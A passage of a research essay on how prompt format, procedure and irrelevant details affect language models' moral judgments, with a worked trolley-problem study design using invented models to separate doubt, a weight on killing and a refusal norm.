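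where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's stance as measured by ratings, m is how far the format shifts it, and s is how gradually the answers change as the stance does. Take m = 0.3 and s = 0.2. If the model is exactly torn (θ = 0), it favours the action in 82% of replies to one question and 18% of replies to the other. If it clearly favours the action (θ = 0.8), the shares are nearly 100% and 92%.

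A small average bias can therefore mean that the format has little effect on a model's answers, or only that the model strongly favours one answer in the dilemmas the researcher chose. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had a small bias even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close to a tie for it, so it seems robust. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but only three dilemmas were close to a tie. For those three, the fitted formula indicates a strong bias towards the word "no" and an opposing bias towards the first position.

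This matters for any study that looks for a break-even number, because at that number the model is by definition undecided. Let f be the format's effect on the log-odds of pushing, positive when pushing takes a "yes" and negative when it takes a "no". The formula for the break-even number becomes

N* = (w − (d + f) × t) / p.

If a model accepts that the rescue will work (p = 1), counts the killing as equal to the loss of ten lives (w = 10) and has no refusal norm (d = 0), then with t = 1 and f = ±3 it breaks even at seven lives in one wording and thirteen in the other. The average is ten, its break-even point without the bias. Averaging removes the bias here because the two shifts are equal and opposite, and the researcher should check that they are.

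### Ratings and free text

Researchers can also ask for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. Huang asked how morally acceptable each action was, in 24 versions that varied the scale, its direction, the wording and whether the question was about the action or its alternative. On a scale from −1 to 1, a configuration's ratings of the same dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, while its ratings of different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35. Only about a tenth of the variation between versions came from chance differences between repeated replies. Sending one prompt a thousand times therefore gives a precise answer to that prompt but leaves most of the uncertainty about the model's stance.

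In another format, the models had to state in their own words the one action they would take, without using "yes", "no" or a letter. Two other models classified the 23,035 replies. They identified the same clear commitment in 97.5% of them and never assigned opposite commitments to the same reply. For each of the 21 configurations tested, Huang correlated the free-text answers with the ratings across dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87, and the free-text answers agreed equally well with the stance from balanced yes-or-no questions.

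Free text doesn't always produce such clear answers. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on everyday conflicts from the same Reddit forum, where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models normally had to choose a verdict, such as blaming the narrator, the other person, both or neither. When they received the story without instructions, the share of replies blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, and 21% gave no verdict. The models mostly offered support and practical advice.

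Huang's prompt told models that they had to decide, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva's unstructured prompt didn't ask for a judgment. The unstructured prompt is closer to how people use chatbots, but it leaves more room for a norm about being supportive to affect the reply. A free-text answer can reflect a norm about how to treat users even if it isn't affected by a preference for "yes" or "no".

### Changing the procedure

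Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the procedure without changing the story. In one version the model had to explain itself before giving a verdict, and in another the instructions moved to the system prompt. Verdicts under these two versions agreed 67.6% of the time. All three versions, including the one without instructions, agreed only 35.7% of the time. Repeating the same prompt changed far fewer verdicts, between 4% and 13% depending on the model.

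These figures probably overstate how often the procedure matters in ordinary conflicts. The researchers chose equal numbers of stories from four kinds of verdict, even though the most common kind, which blames the other person, was also by far the most stable. In the unstructured version, a model had to infer the verdict from each reply. Two people who tried the same task agreed on only 66% of replies, but on 89% when they only had to decide whether the reply blamed the narrator, so some of the disagreement came from the finer categories.

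Reasoning did not remove the problem, since four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. A model that explains itself first may revise its beliefs about the story as it writes, or it may move toward a balanced answer because explanations in its training text usually discuss both sides. The change in verdict alone doesn't show which of these happened.

The way software selects a reply can matter as much as the prompt. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared four small models' answers to World Values Survey questions with those of people in several countries. Mistral 7B justified each answer before giving it. When the software sampled its replies with some randomness, the average squared difference from American answers was 0.022, about as small as the differences between Western countries. When the software always took the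 most likely token, the difference was 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran. A single most likely reply can be a poor summary of the replies a model tends to give.

### Irrelevant details

Even text unrelated to the dilemma can affect an answer. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 60 pleasant, neutral or unpleasant short stories and images, such as a description of a picnic or a foul smell, and placed them before moral scenarios, including those from MoralChoice. To make the stories less relevant, they began each scenario with "Later". They also reversed the order of the two options and averaged the results, so a preference for the first or second option can't explain the effect.

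Unpleasant stories made models more likely to break a moral rule. The effect was largest in Llama 3.2 3B, whose probability of following the rule fell by more than 30% on average, even in scenarios where one option was clearly right. But pleasant and neutral stories also lowered this model's probability of following the rule. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most a little over 10% in any model when compared with neutral stories, so most of Llama's drop came from adding a story of any kind. The three models with the clearest effects were small, with three or four billion parameters, and many of the effects on GPT-4.1 were not statistically significant.

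Shaw and colleagues chose the stories to leave the moral facts unchanged, but a model may still draw inferences from them. Both the stories and the scenarios were in the second person, so a model that reads about "you" having a miserable morning may predict that the same person will behave badly later, and choose accordingly. The choice would then reflect a belief about a character, not a change in how much the model values following rules. Asking what a considerate person should do in the same scenario would help test this explanation.

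### Is there a value to find?

Answers this unstable may mean that some models have no values to measure, only reactions to prompts. Huang tested a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When it answered without reasoning, its ratings of the same dilemma varied by 0.40 between versions, about twice as much as those of the least consistent leading models. The ratings of another, Nemotron-3-Nano, varied by only 0.20, but mainly because it rated nearly every dilemma close to the midpoint. Consistency is weak evidence of values unless the model also rates different dilemmas differently.

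The leading models pass that test. Their ratings, free text and answers to balanced yes-or-no questions rank the same dilemmas in similar orders, which would be unlikely if they only reacted to prompts. Much of the instability also occurs where we would expect a model with a value to waver. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models changed their verdicts most on stories where they had already given varying answers to the same prompt. Even in Röttger and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the same quarter of the political map across all ten rewordings, although they moved a long way within it.

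But a model can rank dilemmas the same way under two formats even if its overall willingness to sacrifice someone changes. If it became equally more willing in every dilemma, the correlation would still be perfect. Something like this happened when Huang reversed whole questions instead of swapping "approve" and "oppose". Claude Haiku 4.5's average stance moved from −0.24 to −0.02, and Sonnet 4.5's from −0.14 to +0.04, while each model's stances under the two methods still correlated at 0.75 or more. A researcher can be fairly confident that such a model objects more to one sacrifice than to another, but less confident about whether it would accept either. A break-even number depends on the model's overall willingness, so it needs more checks than a ranking.

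Huang also kept the text of each dilemma fixed, so the consistency shows only that a model gives similar answers to differently worded questions about the same story. It does not show that the model would respond similarly to a new story with the same moral features. The dilemmas were familiar and may have appeared in the models' training data, which could make the answers more consistent than they would be for new dilemmas.

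### What remains in a corrected stance

A stance that stays the same in every format can still come from a belief, a value or a refusal norm. The three earlier explanations of a break-even number of ten were a heavy weight on killing, doubt about the rescue, and a norm against endorsing violence. The doubting model had half as much noise as the other two (t = 0.5 instead of 1), so that all three made the same choices at every number of lives. At those noise levels, a format bias of ±3 in the log-odds makes each model break even at seven lives in one wording and thirteen in the other. At other noise levels, the size of the shift would depend on the explanation. Either way, averaging across the two wordings returns all three to ten, so the correction removes the format's effect but doesn't show which explanation is right. The single hidden belief that Smolin and Wilder fitted to models' answers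 has a similar limit.

In a dilemma based on events in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial action +0.99, almost the highest possible score, while the leading models averaged −0.67. Huang checked the original replies and found that the model had understood the direction of the scale. It also chose the sacrifice in free text. Its explanations resembled those of a utilitarian who judges each act by its consequences, so it may give less weight to the rule against killing. But it may also have been more confident that the sacrifice would save people, or have had a weaker norm against endorsing one. Huang asked for ratings and decisions, but not for the probability that the sacrifice would work. Before concluding that Gemini and another model disagree about killing, one could ask both for that probability, in new conversations with the same story, to see whether they disagree about the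 facts.

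## A study design that separates the three, worked through

This design for the footbridge case combines several changes to the prompt, because no single change can separate doubt about the rescue, a heavy weight on killing and a refusal norm. The settings, the models (X, Y and Z) and their results are invented. Findings from real experiments appear with the names of their studies.

### The steps

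1. State the stipulations in numbers. N people will die unless the trolley stops, the push is 100% certain to kill the man, there is no chance that anything else will stop the trolley, and in safety trials a body of his weight stopped it a stated number of times out of 100.
2. Ask the model how likely each of these outcomes is, using a new conversation for each question, and average five replies.
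3. Combine four numbers of lives (5, 8, 12 and 20) with three stated chances of success (30%, 60% and 90%).
4. Write each version in two wordings. One asks for advice in violent language, which might trigger a norm, and the other asks in plain language for a judgment about a bystander.
5. Offer "I would rather not answer this kind of question" alongside the two verdicts.
6. Balance the response format by asking whether the model approves of pushing in half the prompts and whether it opposes it in the other half, and by swapping the labels and their order.
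7. Fit the formula for choice to the answers.
8. Use the fitted values to predict answers to new cases.

This makes 24 versions of the story. With eight formats for each and 20 replies per prompt, the researcher collects 3,840 replies about pushing, plus 480 about the stipulations.

The stakes may change what the model believes, so the researcher should also ask for some of the probabilities in the same conversation as the decision. Even a model with a stable belief will give slightly different numbers each time. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* gives a formula for the average difference that chance alone would produce between one new reply and the average of five earlier ones:

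√(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of single replies with and without the decision. If both are 10 percentage points, the formula gives about 8.7 points, so only a larger average difference would suggest that the stakes had changed the belief.

### Fitting the formula

The formula from the earlier discussion of choice is

log-odds of pushing = d + (N × p − w) / t,

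where p is the believed chance that the push will work, w the weight on killing the man, d the effect of the norm and t the noise. The researcher knows N and has asked for p, so the formula describes a straight line in N × p, the expected number of lives saved. The slope of the line is 1/t. Its intercept is d − w/t in the violent wording and −w/t in the plain wording, provided that the plain wording removes the norm completely. The slope and the two intercepts therefore determine the three unknowns:

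t = 1 / slope,

w = −(plain intercept) × t,

d = violent intercept − plain intercept.

For example, a slope of 0.5 and intercepts of −3.75 and −0.5 give t = 2, w = 1 and d = −3.25. But if a norm of −1 remained in the plain wording, the intercept for that wording would be −1.5 instead of −0.5, and the estimate of w would be three lives instead of one.

The line describes only replies that choose a verdict, so the researcher also has to use the bounds for missing answers to report how far refusals could change the result. Alternatively, the formula can include declining as a third option with its own value. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* similarly gave deferring a diagnosis its own cost. This approach assumes that adding a third option does not change the odds between the other two.

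Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that this assumption often fails. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, then added a portfolio that was clearly worse. On an index where 1 means the odds between the original two stayed the same, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. An option to decline differs from a worse portfolio, but it could also shift the odds. Running some of the prompts without that option would show whether it does.

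### Three models that give the same answer

X doubts that the push would work, Y weighs killing heavily, and Z has a strong norm against endorsing violence. All three have the same noise, t = 2. With five people on the track, the log-odds are −1.25 for each of them:

- X: (5 × 0.3 − 4) / 2 = −1.25
- Y: (5 × 1 − 7.5) / 2 = −1.25
- Z: −3.25 + (5 × 1 − 1) / 2 = −1.25

Log-odds of −1.25 correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.25), or 22%. The table shows how often each model pushes when the researcher changes one thing at a time.

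| | X (p = 0.3, w = 4, d = 0) | Y (p = 1, w = 7.5, d = 0) | Z (p = 1, w = 1, d = −3.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case, N = 5 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Twenty people on the track | 73% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Success made credible (p = 1) | 62% | 22% | 22% |
| Norm's trigger removed (d = 0) | 22% | 22% | 88% |
| The man is injured but survives (w falls by three quarters) | 56% | 83% | 29% |

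The table shows each model's later answers, which can be compared with its original 22%. Putting 20 people on the track changes all three models' answers, but changes X's less because X predicts that only six of the 20 will survive. Y and Z would give the same answers at any number of lives, so they still can't be told apart.

X's smaller response to the extra lives doesn't prove that it doubts the rescue will work either. A noisier model that fully accepts that the rescue will work (p = 1, w = 13.3, t = 6.7) would give the same answers as X at every number of lives. Making success credible distinguishes them, because it raises X to 62% and leaves the noisier model at 22%.

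Removing the trigger changes only Z's answers. Neither this change nor the earlier one affects Y, which is weak evidence on its own because a change that failed to work would also leave the answers at 22%. The last row gives more direct evidence about Y. If the man survives with injuries that count a quarter as much as his death, Y's answers change the most, because its answers against pushing depended mainly on his being killed.

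Real models may combine these reasons. A model with p = 0.6, w = 3 and d = −1.25 also pushes 22% of the time. Making success credible raises this to 44%, removing the trigger raises it to 50%, and doing both raises it to 73%. A researcher who made only one change would underestimate how often the model would push with both its doubt and its norm removed.

The numbers of lives should lie near each model's break-even number, about 13 for X and 7.5 for Y and Z. A small pilot can find the right range. As Buchanan and Foster explain, the information in one reply is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing one of the two options. This product is 0.25 at the break-even number but only about 0.002 for Y and Z with 20 people on the track. Balancing the format also matters most near the break-even number.

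### Predicting new cases

Before running a new case, the researcher should write down the fitted formula's predictions. For ten people and a believed 60% chance of success, the formula predicts that Y will push in 32% of replies. It predicts that Z will also push in 32% if the wording is violent, but in 92% if the wording is plain.

Predicting more answers of the same kind is a fairly easy test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes in four areas, such as animals and countries. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of new choices from the same sets, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and area.

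Predictions can still fail in a different setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* compared preferences from 15 standard tests, which mostly examine one concern at a time, with choices in three games where self-interest, fairness and the environment conflict. The tests did not consistently predict what models did in the games, but a formula fitted to one game predicted choices in the others with some success. The new cases in the footbridge design should therefore include different stories in which someone has to kill one person to save several, as well as new numbers for the old story.

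### Does the new wording change the question?

Removing a norm's trigger may also change the act. Suppose that in the plain wording the bystander opens a trapdoor instead of pushing. The killing no longer involves muscular force, so Y might give it less weight. If the weight fell from 7.5 lives to one, Y would open the trapdoor in 88% of replies, just like Z, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that Y had been following a norm.

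The earlier case, in which violent language describes throwing a lifelike dummy off the bridge, can separate Y from Z. Y should approve in 92% of replies because no one is killed. Z should approve in only 32% if its norm responds to the language.

Researchers can also show both wordings to people, whose verdicts should stay the same if the moral question hasn't changed. They can't rely on the model's verdicts for this, because models sometimes give the same verdict even after a change that matters morally. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini rated the two about equally. Researchers can ask the model in a separate conversation who dies in each wording, who causes the death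 and how, to check that it identifies the same facts in both.

### Does the model believe the stated chance?

A model may repeat a stated probability without using it. Suppose the text says 90%, and X reports 90% when asked but still chooses as if the probability were 30%. The fit would then estimate X's noise as 6 instead of 2, and its weight on killing as 12 lives instead of 4. Random errors in the reports distort the estimates much less. When *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* added noise that shifted the reported probabilities by about 10% on average, the median estimates of how models weighed different errors changed by at most 2.5%.

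The model's choices provide a check that doesn't depend on its reports. At a fixed stated chance, the log-odds of pushing rise by p/t for each extra person on the track. A model that accepts both figures should respond three times as strongly to each extra person when the stated chance is 90% as when it is 30%. If it responds equally strongly at both, it is ignoring the stated chance. A model that halves every figure would still pass this check, so the researcher should also ask about consequences, as Slocum and colleagues did with implanted facts. For example, the model could write the railway's incident report or estimate how many ambulances the city should send. If its report describes a trolley that ran through the man and hit the five, it has not accepted that pushing him saves them.

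If a model's weights are available, researchers can also examine its internal activations. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates these activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". In the untrained model, these words appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact.

Stating a probability can also change more than the belief. In the diagnosis experiments in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, models became more decisive when the prompt included a probability, even one they had given earlier, as if the penalty for deferring had grown. When the researchers assumed that only the models' beliefs would change, their predictions of how much the true probabilities would improve decisions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. Letting the penalties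 change too raised the correlation to 0.75, though some of this rise was to be expected because they estimated the new penalties from the same decisions.

If the footbridge text gave X a credible 100% chance of success, part of the rise from 22% to 62% could likewise come from simply stating a number. To check, the researcher can add a version that states X's own estimate of 30%. The rate should stay at 22%. If it rises to 35%, the researcher should compare the credible version with 35% instead of 22%.

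### What if no number of lives is enough?

A model that follows an absolute rule against intentional killing, such as the one Bartels (2008) describes, has no break-even number, but statistical software might still return a weight for it. Suppose the model never pushes in 100 replies with 20 people on the track. Its true rate could be as high as about 3%. If t is 2, p is 1 and no norm applies, the weight is at least 27 lives, with no upper limit. But t can't be estimated from answers that never change, because they have no slope.

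The researcher can check this by raising the number of lives to 1,000 and then to a million. The million-life version would need a different threat, such as a trolley carrying a deadly virus, because that many people can't fit on a tram track. The researcher would then have to ask about the stipulations again. If the answers stay the same, the researcher should report that no break-even number appeared in that range. The dummy version can then help distinguish a constraint against killing from a rule triggered by violent language.

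Models' explanations suggest that many of them consider the numbers. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) analysed explanations for more than 600 trolley problems. Advanced models appealed more to consequences when the numbers on the two sides were very unequal, and more to duties and rights when they were similar. These are only the reasons models state, so the researcher still has to test whether their choices depend on the numbers.

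### Does the model recognise the case?

A model trained on thousands of discussions of the footbridge case may repeat the usual verdict. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers in the switch and footbridge cases and attributes the contrast to what the models have learned about how people describe the moral importance of personal force. If so, the answer may depend less on the story's details than the formula implies.

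A model that recognises a dilemma can also fill in facts that the researcher left out. When Himmelreich gave GPT-4o only the name of the trolley problem, one reply asked which scenario he meant but also supplied the usual five deaths and one death from "the classic Trolley Problem". The model may recognise the case even when the prompt describes it in full.

A better check is to write a new story with the same structure and not publish it. Sauter and Schirmer chose the MoralChoice dataset partly because its dilemmas were new, unlike trolley and lifeboat problems, but it has been public since 2023 and newer models may have been trained on it. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) drew 12 new cases from an unpublished collection, and an independent moral philosopher selected the final set. The researcher can also keep the famous setting and change a decisive fact. For example, the man could wear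 a harness that ensures he lands unhurt. If the answer is still that pushing him would be wrong because it would kill him, the model is probably repeating a familiar response.

### Testing the method on models with known weights

Researchers can test an estimation method by training a model to have particular preferences and then trying to recover them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. They trained the models on 50 choices by each chooser without showing them the weights, then estimated the weights from 50 new choices.

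The estimates correlated with the true weights at 0.84 and 0.87. The models' descriptions of their weights were less accurate, correlating with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Further training on accurate descriptions raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. Before any training, the models' descriptions were almost unrelated to the weights, so the trained models weren't just guessing what most people want from a condo.

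Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family. They found that a model can learn to choose by a set of weights well before it can describe them.

| Qwen3-32B | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between true weights and weights estimated from choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
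| Correlation between estimated weights and the model's description | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their descriptions were negatively correlated with their choices. So in the footbridge design, asking the model how many lives the killing counts for would be a poor substitute for fitting w.

These correlations don't show whether a method gets the size of a weight right, since doubling every estimate would leave them unchanged. Buchanan and Foster tested the size directly. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to value a portfolio at

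μ − β × (σ² + μ²),

where μ is its expected return, σ is the standard deviation of its return, and β is how strongly the model avoids risk. Estimates from choices the copies had not seen in training were close to the targets.

| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The errors are about 13% and 1% of the targets. The paper says both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both lie outside the intervals calculated from its own standard errors. The errors are still small compared with the differences between the 12 ordinary models, whose values ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011.

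This test was favourable to the method because the prompts stated each portfolio's return and risk, the models answered with a single token, and the training used the same formula that Buchanan and Foster later fitted. It shows that choices can reveal a weight accurately when the formula is right and the model accepts the stated facts. Those conditions may not hold for the footbridge case.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-4o to maximise its own payoff in economic games and another to balance self-interest with a Kantian concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both copies then said a self-driving car should save the larger number of people. When family members would be at risk in the car, the self-interested copy became less willing to buy it, while the moral copy's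 preference remained stable. The trained preferences therefore affected answers about life and death, but the study did not test whether the size of a weight on killing could be recovered.

Instructions are an easier way to give a model known preferences, but the model may not follow them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* instructed models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities. The estimates broadly matched the instructions, though more closely for some models and games than for others. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* told models how much weight to give each kind of diagnostic error. The estimated weights usually moved towards the stated ones, but they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and in 25% with minimal effort. In such cases, the method may have estimated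 the weights wrongly, or the model may not have followed the instructions.

Implanted beliefs allow a similar test of methods for detecting belief. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a false fact showed few internal signs of treating it as false, but still showed such signs for false facts outside their training. Researchers could therefore use the Jacobian lens to identify which fact had been implanted. But the footbridge design requires recovering a degree of belief, such as 30%, and these facts were either true or false.

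None of these studies gave one model a doubt, a weight on killing and a norm that were all known. Researchers could do this by training copies of a model to resemble X, Y and Z. X would be trained on engineering reports in which a body stops a trolley in 30% of trials, Y would be trained on choices that count a killing as 7.5 lives, and Z would be trained on refusals to endorse anything in violent language. A fourth copy would get all three kinds of training. A separate team that didn't know which copy was which would then run the full design and estimate p, w and d for each.

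The training might not produce quite what the researchers intended. Z, for example, might learn from the refusals to treat killing as worse than before, which would raise w as well as lower d. The correlation of 0.84 for GPT-4o has the same ambiguity, because it reflects both how well the model learned the weights and how well the method recovered them. The researchers should therefore test each copy on cases where only one factor matters before handing the copies over. For Z, they could describe throwing the dummy in both violent and plain language, and describe the killing only in plain language. If Z objects to the killing more than it did before training, it has acquired a value along with the norm.
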